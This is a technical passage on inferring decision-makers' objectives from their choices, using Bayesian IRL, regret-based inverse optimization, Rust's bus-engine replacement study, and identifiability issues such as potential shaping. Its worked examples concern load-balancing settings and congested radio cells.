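Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, assigns a probability to each candidate reward function instead of picking a single best one. Before seeing the choices, the analyst gives each candidate a probability, called the prior. The softmax formula then gives the probability of the recorded choices under each candidate. The analyst multiplies the two and rescales the results to get the updated probabilities, called the posterior.

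Suppose the analyst considers the three values of w from the original table (0.2, 1 and 2) equally plausible and takes β to be 1. The softmax probabilities of choosing medium under these values are 31, 72 and 12 percent, respectively. After one choice of medium, the probabilities of the three values of w become 27, 63 and 10 percent. After a second, they become 15, 83 and 2 percent. With many weights, there are too many candidates to list, so the method samples reward functions from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits more probable ones more often. The spread of the sample indicates how uncertain the weights are.

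Ramachandran and Amir treat departures from the best action as errors and compute Q values with the ordinary Bellman equation, which amounts to assuming that the expert will choose perfectly from next week on. In the switching example, this gives a 67 percent probability of switching, against 53 percent from the soft equation. The soft equation gives a lower probability because it includes the value of waiting, as the hidden factors may make switching more attractive next week. The two versions agree when there is only a single choice to make.

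The prior lets the analyst use outside knowledge, such as an engineer's remark that dropped calls matter a great deal. It can also introduce a preference the analyst never intended. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the maximum-margin algorithm finds the most probable reward function under a prior favoring rewards that are zero almost everywhere.

### Inverse optimization and regret

The softmax formula sums over every option, which is easy with three settings. But a production plan at Dow covers eight products and 200 time periods, so there are too many possible plans to list. Inverse optimization handles such problems with software that finds the best plan for a given objective without listing the rest.

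*Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) divides the field's methods by whether they require a perfect fit. The classical methods allow only objectives under which the recorded decision is exactly optimal, and usually pick the one closest to an initial guess. For a single choice of medium, these are the values from 1/3 to 4/3, so an initial guess of 2 would give 4/3. Newer methods allow an imperfect fit and minimize a loss, which measures how far the recorded decisions are from optimal.

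*Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, by Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, presents an early method of this kind. It applies to smooth problems, where an optimal decision must satisfy a known set of equations, and it looks for the weights under which the observed decisions come closest to satisfying them. Keshavarz and colleagues warn that any such method must rule out setting every weight to zero, which would make every decision optimal and the fit perfect. One way to do this is to fix a weight in advance, as the load-balancing score does by giving throughput a weight of 1.

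Dixit and colleagues used a measure called suboptimality loss, which is the total regret of the recorded plans. Regret is how much worse a plan is than the best one available, according to the objective under consideration. Writing C(x) for the weighted cost of a plan x, and ε for the regret allowed to each recorded plan, their problem is to

minimize the sum of all ε + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

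such that C(recorded plan) − C(x) ≤ ε for every feasible plan x.

The term with λ favors objectives with few and small weights. Because there are far too many feasible plans to write out every condition, the solution proceeds by a cutting-plane loop:

1. Find the best weights while comparing each recorded plan with only a short list of alternatives. This is a linear program, which is quick to solve.
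2. With those weights, compute the best feasible plan for each recorded case.
3. If that plan beats the recorded one by more than the regret allowed, add it to the list and return to the first step.

The loop ends when no recorded plan needs a new alternative, when the results change little between rounds, or after a set number of rounds (20 at Dow). Dixit and colleagues inferred the weights from 50 of their 70 plans and tested the predictions on the other 20, repeating this with five random splits of the data.

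With one choice of medium and a small λ, the loop starts with an empty list, so the first weight is w = 0. At that weight, high scores 16 and medium scores 14, so high joins the list. The next weight is w = 1/3, the smallest that removes medium's regret relative to high, 2 − 6w. No setting beats medium at that weight, so the loop stops without adding low to the list.

The result can be misleading when choices vary. For the 100 choices split 16, 79 and 5, and any w between 1/3 and 4/3, total regret is

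16(4 − 3w) + 5(6w − 2) = 54 − 18w

which falls as w rises. Beyond 4/3 total regret increases again, because low becomes the best setting and the 79 choices of medium start to count as mistakes. The minimum is at w = 4/3, although the choices came from a softmax model with w = 0.8. The engineer chose low more often than high, so the cheapest way to reduce total regret is to raise w until choosing low costs nothing. More data would not correct this, since the split would stay the same.

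This is an instance of a known weakness. Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models*, cite a 2018 proof by Anil Aswani and colleagues that losses of this type can be statistically inconsistent, meaning that the estimate need not approach the true value as data accumulate. Gupta and Zhang instead minimize the distance between the recorded decisions and the model's predictions. In the load-balancing example, every w between 1/3 and 4/3 predicts medium, so minimizing this distance yields the whole interval, which at least contains 0.8. The estimate would be more precise for a setting with a continuous range, where each w might predict a slightly different value.

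The drawback is the computation needed to find weights whose optimal decisions lie close to all the recorded ones, because the search must also solve for a full set of predicted decisions. Dixit and colleagues judged this too demanding for whole-number decisions like Dow's, so they minimized regret instead. Their weights could therefore be biased if planners departed from their best plans more often in one direction than in another.

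### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust's study of bus-engine replacement estimated the objective of a real maintenance manager, Harold Zurcher. He gave Rust maintenance records for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of every repair. Rust estimated the model on 104 of these buses, 67 newer ones and 37 from 1975. They provided 8,156 monthly decisions to keep or replace an engine, of which only 60 were replacements.

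The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 steps of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher can keep the engine and pay the running costs for its mileage, or pay for a replacement and go back to zero. Running costs have several parts:

running cost = normal maintenance + (chance of a breakdown × cost of a breakdown)

The cost of a breakdown includes towing, repairs and lost goodwill. Rust had no records of breakdowns or maintenance spending, so he could infer only the sum of these costs from Zurcher's choices. He also could not infer the sum's absolute level, because a cost that Zurcher pays whether or not he replaces the engine has no effect on the decision. Rust therefore set the running cost of a new engine to zero and estimated how fast it rises with mileage.

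If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. A common remedy is to add a random error to the predicted choice. Rust rejected this as inconsistent, because Zurcher would be optimizing in the theoretical model but departing from the optimum at random in the statistical one. Instead, Rust added hidden factors to the costs. For example, a failed component might raise the cost of keeping an engine that month, and full service bays might raise the cost of replacing it.

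These factors have Gumbel distributions, so the choice probabilities are the softmax probabilities with β set to 1. Rust computed the estimates with the nested fixed point algorithm. Its inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for one guess at the costs, and its outer loop adjusts the guess to make Zurcher's decisions more probable. Each guess took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

Rust did this for a forward-looking manager, with a monthly discount factor of γ = 0.9999, and for a myopic one, with γ = 0. The myopic manager replaces an engine only when this month's costs justify it. The table shows the estimates when running costs rise linearly with mileage. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better the forward-looking model fits, and the p-value is the chance of a statistic at least that large if Zurcher were myopic.

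| | Newer buses | 1975 buses | All 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, γ = 0.9999 | 11.73 | 10.08 | 9.76 |
| Rise in running cost, γ = 0.9999 | 4.83 | 2.29 | 2.63 |
| Replacement cost, γ = 0 | 8.30 | 7.64 | 7.31 |
| Rise in running cost, γ = 0 | 109.90 | 71.51 | 70.28 |
| Likelihood-ratio statistic | 4.76 | 3.75 | 12.78 |
| p-value | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.0004 |

The replacement costs are in units set by the size of the hidden factors, and the rise in running costs is in thousandths of a unit per month for each 5,000 miles. Both can be converted to dollars using actual engine prices. For the newer buses, a replacement cost of 11.73 units corresponds to $9,499, so one unit is worth about $810. An engine with 200,000 miles on it then costs about $156 a month more to run than a new one. The same calculation for the 1975 buses gives about $68. These results agree with Rust's simpler inference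 that running costs rose faster on the newer buses, and they add an estimate of how much faster.

The myopic model can explain the same decisions only if running costs are far larger. It implies that a newer bus with 200,000 miles on its engine costs about $5,000 a month more to run, over half the price of a replacement. A forward-looking manager would replace the engine for a much smaller monthly saving, because a new engine keeps saving money for years. The choice of discount factor changed the inferred running cost more than 30-fold.

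Rust's data give fairly strong evidence against myopia. Separate tests reject myopia at the 5 percent level for the newer buses and narrowly fail to reject it for the 1975 buses, and adding the two statistics gives a joint p-value of about 0.014. Rust concluded that the data clearly reject myopia, but the smallest p-value comes from pooling all 104 buses, and Rust's own tests show that the two groups differ too much to pool.

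The result also held up when rechecked. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) found that the original code rounded mileage the wrong way in months with a replacement. Correcting this barely changed the test results, with p-values of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.052 for the 1975 ones.

The shape of the running costs is harder to determine from the data. Rust tried several curves, including linear, square-root and cubic, and no test could reject any of them. Rust preferred the linear and square-root curves partly for their simplicity and partly because they fitted what was known about the buses. The model also draws new hidden factors each month, even though an engine that runs unusually well one month will probably do so the next. Rust calls this independence a strong assumption.

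### Single settings, sequences and large systems

The softmax model suits a setting that has a few possible values and does not affect later weeks. It needs no transition probabilities, allows for inconsistent choices, and shows how precisely the weights are estimated. Inverse optimization is more practical when the decision is a large plan with many constraints, as at Dow, although the result depends on the loss function.

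When changing a setting has lasting benefits or drawbacks, the analyst needs maximum causal entropy IRL or dynamic discrete choice. With a state as simple as Zurcher's, the choice between them depends mostly on which software is available. Computing time becomes a problem as the number of states grows, because the number of operations in each step of the standard algorithm rises with the cube of the number of states.

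The analyst can save time by solving the decision problem less often. In a method that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993, the analyst first estimates from the data how often the expert takes each action in each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the analyst can use these frequencies to compute the discounted features just once, then run an ordinary logit estimation. The estimates are noisier when some states rarely occur. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner loop differently, with reported speedups of up to a thousandfold.

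A radio cell whose state includes traffic, neighbors, hardware and current settings may have too many states for any method that lists them. Several recent estimators replace the list with an approximation fitted to recorded transitions, so the analyst does not have to specify the transition probabilities. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) combined Hotz and Miller's approach with temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that estimates long-run values from one recorded step at a time. GLADIUS, also from 2025, fits one neural network to the value of each action and another to the expected value of the next state, then recovers the reward from the difference. It requires the analyst to know the reward of one action in every state.

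Adversarial methods train one program to imitate the expert and another to distinguish the imitation from the expert's behavior, improving both until the second can no longer tell them apart. The simplest version yields a reward that works only in the original environment. A 2018 variant, AIRL, separates the reward from the effects of the environment, but it is guaranteed to do so only if outcomes are certain and the reward doesn't depend on the action. Neither condition fits an engineer who incurs a penalty for changing a setting.

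Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) relax these conditions in a study of people who read serialized fiction online. Their readers can always stop, and stopping has a known reward of zero, which fixes the scale for the other rewards. Leaving a setting unchanged doesn't provide the same reference point for an engineer's choices, because an unchanged cell keeps producing throughput and dropping calls. Its reward isn't zero, and assuming that it is would distort the other estimates.

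Methods that do not use transition probabilities also assume that the expert's beliefs match the records, and they need many examples of each kind of transition, which engineers who tune cautiously rarely produce. For most configuration logs, a small model of a few parameters that engineers are known to review is probably a better starting point than a neural network fitted to the whole network's history.

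## What the choices leave undetermined

An objective is identifiable if unlimited data on behavior would single it out. Even if the analyst had unlimited records, knew every option and its effects, and had the right behavior model, many objectives would usually fit the engineer's choices equally well. Some lead to the same predictions, so the differences between them don't matter. Others fit everything the engineer has done so far but lead to different predictions about what the engineer would do after a software upgrade.

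### A second site narrows the range

In the load-balancing example, the choice of medium put w, the weight on dropped calls, between 1/3 and 4/3. If the engineer reviews that cell every week and always chooses medium, the range never shrinks, because every week offers the same three options. Narrowing it takes a choice between different options. Suppose the same engineer also sets a second cell:

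| Setting | Throughput | Dropped calls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 2 |
| Medium | 12 | 4 |
| High | 15 | 7 |

Here the engineer chooses high. For high to score at least as well as the other two,

15 − 7w ≥ 10 − 2w, so w ≤ 1

15 − 7w ≥ 12 − 4w, so w ≤ 1

Together, the two cells put w between 1/3 and 1.

The second cell narrows the range for w because it offers 1 Mbit/s of throughput for each extra tenth of a percent of dropped calls, and 1 lies inside the old range. A cell with a rate of 2 would have added nothing, since an engineer with any w up to 4/3 would accept that trade. Enough cells with different rates between 1/3 and 1 would shrink the range almost to a point, if the engineer applies the same w in every cell. The present range still doesn't determine the best setting after the smaller of the two upgrades in the original example, because that setting depends on whether w is above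 or below 2/3. The engineer's choice in a third cell with a rate of 2/3 would show which it is.

Under the softmax model, unlimited data from a single cell would determine both w and β exactly, provided the score is a weighted sum of throughput and dropped calls. Without that assumption, the choices determine only the gaps between the three scores. With β at 1, the earlier 79 choices of medium and 5 of high imply a gap of about 2.76 points, but the scores could be 10 and 7.24, or 110 and 107.24. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because doubling every gap and halving β leaves the choices unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) follows the usual convention of fixing the equivalent of β at 1, as do the examples below.

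Not knowing the level of the scores is a problem only when engineers make a sequence of choices, because the value of this week's setting then depends partly on the level of next week's score.

### What a sequence of choices reveals

In a sequential problem, the softmax probabilities depend on the long-run values Q(s, a). With β = 1,

ln(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

so the choices show how much better one action is than another in the same state. They don't show how much of that advantage comes this week and how much comes later. They also don't show whether the engineer would rather be in one state than another.

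*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that a policy contains too few numbers to determine the reward function. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, n fewer than needed, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. For Harold Zurcher's bus engines, with 90 mileage steps and two actions, there are 180 rewards, but even a perfect record of how often Zurcher replaced engines at each mileage would give only 90 numbers.

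This count leaves out the transition probabilities and the discount factor, treating them as known, whereas Rawat and Rust include them among the unknowns. If any mileage could follow any other, Zurcher's beliefs about transitions would add about 16,000 unknowns.

The n missing numbers have a simple interpretation. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward function:

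r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the sum runs over next states. The new rewards lead to exactly the same choices as the old ones. This change is called potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied it in 1999 as a way to give a learning program helpful hints without altering which policy is best.

Under shaping, an engineer who enters a state with a potential of 5 receives 5γ points, then loses 5 points a week later. Discounted to the time of entry, that loss is worth 5γ points and cancels the gain. Only the loss in the first week has no earlier gain to cancel it, so shaping changes the total by −Φ(s), where s is the starting state. That amount is the same whatever the engineer does and therefore cannot affect a decision.

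According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity once the transition probabilities and the discount factor are fixed. Cao and colleagues prove a version of this for the softmax model. Whatever long-run value the analyst assigns to each state, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed choices.

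The result requires every action to have some chance of being taken. If an engineer always picks the best action, we can't tell from the choices whether the rejected actions were slightly worse or much worse. This second ambiguity produces the range for w in the load-balancing example.

### A congested cell before and after an upgrade

To see what shaping can do to a prediction, take a cell that is either normal or congested, with γ = 0.9. A normal cell scores 0 each week, needs no decision and stays normal. When the cell is congested, the engineer can retune it, which costs 1 point and restores normal service by next week, or leave it, which costs 2 points and keeps it congested. Now shape these rewards with a potential of 5 on the congested state and 0 on the normal one:

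retune: −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −6

leave: −2 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −2.5

The shaped rewards make leaving look much cheaper than retuning. Even so, retuning is still the better choice once later weeks count:

| Plan for a congested cell | Total with original rewards | Total with shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Retune now | −1 | −6 |
| Leave for one week, then retune | −2.9 | −7.9 |
| Never retune | −20 | −25 |

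Every total is 5 lower in the last column, so the plans' order and the gaps between them stay the same. An engineer who chooses by softmax would retune 85 percent of the time with either set of rewards.

The two sets of rewards imply different motives for retuning. With the original rewards, a week of congestion is worse than retuning, so the engineer would retune even if only this week mattered. With the shaped rewards, retuning is 3.5 points worse than congestion this week, and the engineer does it only to avoid more congested weeks.

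Suppose that new software clears congestion by the following week on its own. Both actions then lead to a normal cell, so only this week's rewards matter. Retuning is still better under the original rewards (−1 against −2), but leaving the cell alone is better under the shaped rewards (−2.5 against −6). The softmax model predicts that the engineer will retune 73 percent of the time under the original rewards and 3 percent under the shaped ones. No record from before the upgrade, however long, could show which prediction was right.

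The mistake arises because the shaped reward for leaving the cell alone, −2.5, includes a bonus of 4.5 points for still being congested next week. After the upgrade the cell is no longer congested next week, so the bonus should not apply. If the analyst knew the potential, they could recalculate the reward as −2 + 0 − 5 = −7, and retuning would again be best. For this reason, as Cao and colleagues point out, the original 1999 form of shaping, which attaches the potential to the state that actually follows, preserves the best policy in every environment. But an IRL estimate is usually one number for each state and action, with any such bonus already included.

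Another ambiguity arises if rewards can depend on what happens next. Before the upgrade, a cell left alone always stayed congested, so the 2 points could be a penalty for leaving it alone or for finding it still congested a week later. If the penalty is for the congestion, leaving the cell alone carries no penalty after the upgrade, and the engineer should stop retuning. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this S′-redistribution, which means moving reward between possible next states without changing its average. An extreme case is changing the reward for an outcome that never occurs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the data leave this ambiguity open and the new environment differs in enough states, the inferred reward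 function can be almost anything there.

### Fixing the reward by assumption

One remedy is to know the reward of one action in each state, which supplies the n missing numbers. If the analyst knows that retuning subtracts 1 point and that a normal cell scores 0, the potential of 5 is impossible, because it would make retuning subtract 6.

The inferred rewards are right only if the assumption is true, and the analyst can't test it using the choices. Suppose the analyst assumes that leaving a cell alone has a reward of 0, since nobody does any work. A potential of −20 changes that reward from −2 to 0 and makes the reward for retuning 19. These rewards fit the original choices perfectly, but they predict that the engineer will almost always retune after the upgrade, when the true figure is 73 percent. The analyst has mistaken the entire long-run advantage of retuning over never retuning, which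 is 19 points, for a reward received this week.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that a weaker fact is enough, namely the average reward in each state under some reference policy. The analyst could get this from separate data. For example, an operator might have engineers rate a sample of cells that follow the rule-book, then use the average rating for each type of cell. It is unclear whether engineers can give such ratings on a consistent scale.

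A different assumption restricts the form of the reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) traces the practice of giving one action zero reward to Rust's engine-replacement model. The key restriction in that model is that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage. A potential that varied with mileage would make the replacement cost vary too, so the restriction allows only a constant potential, which has no effect on predictions. If old engines had a resale value that fell with mileage, the restriction would be false. The difference would then appear in the model's estimated running costs, and the model could still fit Zurcher's decisions.

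Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of known features is also a restriction of this kind. It allows a shaped reward only if that reward is also a weighted sum of the same features, which becomes less likely as the list of features gets shorter. However, the inference then depends entirely on having the right list.

### Watching the same engineer under different conditions

The analyst can resolve the ambiguity while relying less on assumptions by observing choices in two environments. After the upgrade, both actions lead to a normal cell, so a retuning rate of 73 percent means that retuning is 1 point better this week. Before the upgrade, the rate of 85 percent meant that retuning was 1.76 points better in total. The other 0.76 must come from avoiding congestion in later weeks. Separating the immediate and later parts lets the analyst recover all the rewards, except for a constant that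 could be added to all of them.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the two environments are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. If a potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped rewards, those rewards fit both sets of choices, so the analyst can't rule them out. The remedy works when only constant potentials produce such a match.

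Two engineers with different discount factors can replace two environments if they share a reward function and the analyst knows both discount factors. A colleague who cares only about the current week would retune the congested cell 73 percent of the time even without the upgrade. So would the original engineer in the last week before the operator permanently shuts the cell down. Cao and colleagues show that changes in behavior as a known end date approaches can also identify the rewards up to a constant. For this to work, the rewards must stay the same over time, the analyst must know what the final state is worth to the engineer, and the available actions must lead to sufficiently varied histories.

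Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. The test stacks the rows

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

for all the actions. The resulting matrix has 2n columns, one for the potential of each state in each environment. The choices identify the rewards up to a constant exactly when its rank, the number of independent columns, is 2n − 1. In 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35.

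Passing the test doesn't guarantee a precise answer. If the upgrade cleared congestion only one week in twenty, the retuning rate would fall from 85.3 to 84.7 percent, and distinguishing that drop from chance would take more than 30,000 decisions in each period. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the rewards.

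### Conditions that engineers can't influence

Many real environments fail the test. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable that evolves regardless of what anyone does, no number of experts is enough to identify the rewards, even up to a constant. For example, adding 3 points to every reward in holiday weeks changes no decision about the congested cell, because no setting affects when holidays occur. To the extent that engineers can't influence traffic or weather, the analyst can't learn whether they find busy or stormy weeks worse than ordinary ones.

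This ambiguity often doesn't affect predictions. Rolland and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid in changing wind, using 400 states. They observed experts who each faced a different wind pattern. Adding experts narrowed the possible rewards until there were four, and more experts didn't narrow them further. The rewards were still not fully identified, but a policy trained on the recovered rewards was optimal in a new wind pattern. The general condition for this is that observing an expert in the new environment would not narrow the possible rewards any further.

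Rolland and colleagues found the same in a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates on its own. Data from two environments did not identify the rewards but were enough to predict investment when productivity fluctuated much more. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same kind of data identified the weights exactly. That assumption rules out a bonus for productive years, because such a bonus is not one of the three features.

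### Learning from less skilled colleagues

An operator may also have records from engineers of different ability. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider an analyst who observes one optimal expert and several others, and knows the most that each of the others falls short. Suppose that the best engineer chooses medium at the first load-balancing cell and a junior colleague chooses high. If the analyst knows that the colleague's choice is at most 1 point worse, then

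(14 − 5w) − (16 − 11w) ≤ 1, so w ≤ 1/2

and the range for w shrinks from between 1/3 and 4/3 to between 1/3 and 1/2. The colleague's choice helps because it differs from the best engineer's and is known to be nearly as good. A colleague who also chose medium would add nothing. Neither would one who chose high but might be 6 points worse, because that allows any w up to 4/3.

This method reduces the uncertainty about how bad the rejected actions are, but not the ambiguity from potential shaping. It would help with a one-off setting but not with the congested cell's upgrade. It is also hard to apply, because the analyst has to know the gap between engineers in points of the objective they are still trying to infer. A manager may know which engineers are better, but probably not by how many points.

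### Why the discount factor is hard to identify

Most of these remedies take the discount factor as given, and an analyst can infer little about it from the choices alone. Cao and colleagues' result holds for any discount factor below 1, so if the rewards are unrestricted, some reward function will fit the observed choices whatever value the analyst assumes. An engineer who ignores the future would also retune the congested cell 85 percent of the time if the penalty for leaving it alone were 2.76 points instead of 2. Rust could test whether Zurcher was myopic only because the model restricted how running costs rise with mileage. If Rust had allowed a separate running cost at every mileage, the myopic and forward-looking models would both have fitted perfectly.

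A change that affects only the future provides some evidence. After the upgrade, the myopic engineer would still retune 85 percent of the time, while the forward-looking one would drop to 73 percent. A drop would rule out myopia but would not determine the discount factor. An engineer with γ = 0.5, a penalty of 1.67 points for retuning and a penalty of 2.67 for leaving would behave exactly like the original forward-looking engineer before and after the upgrade. To tell the two apart, the analyst would need one more fact, such as the true penalty for retuning. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 proof by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that the discount factor is identifiable if beliefs are accurate and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions.

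In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) try to infer both the reward function and the discount factors from several experts who share the same rewards but discount the future differently, such as intensive care doctors, some of whom take patients off ventilators sooner than others. The paper shows that if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits all the experts or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be wrong. In the experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any fit. Rawat and Rust say this shows that such data identify both the rewards and the discount factors, but the evidence for that is experimental, not a general proof.

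### What a company's own records could supply

Large operators' greatest advantage is probably that they have many cells. For a one-off setting, each cell with a different trade-off can narrow the range for w. For settings with lasting effects, differences in terrain, hardware and neighboring cells can provide the different environments that Cao and colleagues require. The cells must share a reward function, though, so comparing cells run by one group of engineers is safer than comparing markets. Even within a group, objectives may differ between cells if engineers give dropped calls more weight near a hospital than in a shopping district.

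Software upgrades avoid that problem, since the same engineers run the same cells before and after. Rolland and colleagues suggest this kind of evidence, in which one expert adapts to an environment that changes over time. A useful upgrade changes what happens after a choice but not the engineer's reward. An upgrade that also made retuning quicker would change the reward, and so would any upgrade if how much an engineer minds leaving a cell congested depends on whether the congestion clears. The engineers also need time to learn what the new software does, so their choices in the first weeks may still reflect the old transition probabilities.

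Traffic shifts reveal less about engineers' objectives. A new stadium or a tourist season changes how traffic evolves, but engineers don't control that change, so these shifts can't identify the full reward function. They may still narrow the possible reward functions enough to predict what engineers would do under other traffic patterns, as different winds did in the grid simulation.

Different discount factors are harder to find. A contractor who will never see the cell again presumably cares less about next month than the engineer who maintains it, but contractors mostly load rule-book values and may not share the engineer's objective. A planned shutdown date is more promising because it shortens the same engineer's horizon by a known amount. But engineers may also stop caring about the old equipment as the date approaches, which would change the reward along with the horizon.

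An action with a known reward is rarer still. Labor time and equipment prices are on record, but they account for only part of an action's reward. Switching a carrier off comes close to having a known reward of zero, since the carrier then delivers no data and drops no calls. But its traffic moves to other carriers, so the reward may not be zero. Engineers would also have to switch carriers off often enough, in every kind of situation, for the choice to be informative.

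### Predictions that don't depend on the missing numbers

An analyst who can't identify the true reward function can still check whether all the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer. Skalse and colleagues frame the problem this way, comparing the ambiguity each data source leaves with the ambiguity each use can tolerate.

Comparisons between policies in the original environment pass this test. Never retuning a congested cell is 19 points worse than retuning it now, whether the analyst uses the original rewards (−20 against −1) or the shaped ones (−25 against −6). Van der Laan and colleagues prove that such differences are the same for every reward function that fits the choices, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. The analyst can therefore skip estimating the rewards and use the logarithm of each choice probability instead. Here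 the logarithms are −0.16 for retuning and −1.92 for leaving the cell alone. Leaving it alone forever adds up to −19.2, which is again 19 points worse than retuning now.

The analyst can also predict what the engineer would choose if an option were removed. If a vendor withdrew the high load-balancing setting, the engineer who chose low in 16 of 100 cases, medium in 79 and high in 5 would choose medium about 83 percent of the time. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the analyst can make the same kind of prediction for sequences of choices and calculate how much the engineer would lose.

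Adding a known number of points to an action's cost is also safe. If retuning cost 4 points more, retuning now would total −5 with the original rewards and −10 with the shaped ones, still better than the −20 and −25 for never retuning. Changing the cost by a percentage is not safe. If retuning became five times as costly, the totals would be −5 and −30, so retuning would still be better under the original rewards but worse than never retuning under the shaped ones. An operator planning to double the paperwork for each change would therefore need to know its current cost.

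Predictions are generally unsafe when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, unless the data pass a test like Rolland and colleagues'. In 2021, Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues reached a similarly mixed conclusion about economic models. In a passage that Rawat and Rust quote, they advise caution because predictions can depend heavily on the assumptions used to pick one reward function, but they also find important classes of predictions that do not.

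When a prediction depends on the missing numbers, the analyst can work out which fact would settle it. For the congested cell, the prediction after the upgrade holds for every potential below 1.11 and reverses for every potential above it. At 1.11, retuning the cell and leaving it alone are equally bad this week. The analyst can therefore ask the engineer whether, leaving aside what happens later, a week of congestion is worse than the trouble of retuning, and doesn't need to measure the potential.

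## What it means to call a choice approximately optimal

All these estimates assume that engineers choose near-optimally, but without further restrictions on the reward function, that assumption can't be wrong. A reward function that gives every action the same score makes every policy optimal, including one that picks settings at random. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterizing all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and these always include constant ones.

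### Rewards that fit any behavior

The softmax model rules out a constant reward for most records, because it would make every option equally likely. But it has a trivial solution of its own, which Rawat and Rust describe. With β = 1, set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the engineer takes it:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

Assume that later weeks are worth nothing in any state. Then Q(s, a) equals ln π(a | s), and the soft value of each state is the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities, which is ln 1 = 0. Later weeks are therefore worth nothing, as assumed, and the predicted probabilities equal the observed ones for any transition probabilities and discount factor.

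Suppose a menu lists its options alphabetically as high, low and medium. An engineer picks high 90 percent of the time, only because it is the top entry, and picks low and medium 5 percent of the time each. Rewards of −0.11 for high and −3.00 for each of the other two fit these choices perfectly, but they wrongly describe the engineer as strongly preferring high.

The claim that an engineer optimizes can therefore be tested only if the analyst fixes the features, constraints and beliefs before looking at the choices. An analyst who can adjust any one of these afterward can make the observed choice optimal. They could add a feature that equals 1 for the chosen setting and 0 for the others, or a constraint that makes the other settings unavailable. They could also change the beliefs they attribute to the engineer. If an engineer with w = 2 chooses high, the choice becomes optimal once we suppose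 that they expected at most 5 tenths of a percent of dropped calls instead of 11.

Even with all three fixed, some data can't be used to test the claim. Whatever the engineer chose in the original load-balancing cell, some w would have explained it. Testing the claim requires options, or combinations of choices, that no allowed objective can explain.

### Regret and its units

Few engineers will choose exactly optimally, so the usual claim is that their choices are close to optimal. A choice is ε-optimal if its regret, the gap between its score and the best available score, is at most ε. With w = 1, medium scores 9 and high scores 5, so choosing high has a regret of 4 and is ε-optimal for any ε of 4 or more.

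A regret of 4 means nothing until the scale of the objective is fixed. Dividing every score by 100 doesn't change which choice is best, but it cuts the regret to 0.04. For any positive ε, a large enough divisor makes any engineer ε-optimal. The load-balancing score fixes the scale by giving throughput a weight of 1, so the regret is 4 Mbit/s, which an operator can judge.

A ratio of two scores has no units, but it makes sense only when zero has a meaning, as it does for a total cost in dollars. The zero of an inferred score is usually arbitrary. Chan and colleagues describe a relative measure that compares the objective value of the observed decision with the best possible value. By that measure, high falls 44 percent short of medium, because it scores 4 points less than medium's 9. Adding 100 points to every score also changes no choice, but it reduces the shortfall to 4 percent.

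Another option is to compare the engineer with someone who chooses at random. If w is 0.8, the engineer who chose low in 16 of 100 cases, medium in 79 and high in 5 has an average regret of 0.40 Mbit/s, against 1.47 for random choice. The engineer avoids 73 percent of the regret of random choice, and this figure stays the same if the scores are rescaled or a constant is added to them. However, it depends on which settings are available. If there were a fourth setting with a score of 0 and the engineer's choices stayed the same, the figure would rise to 89 percent.

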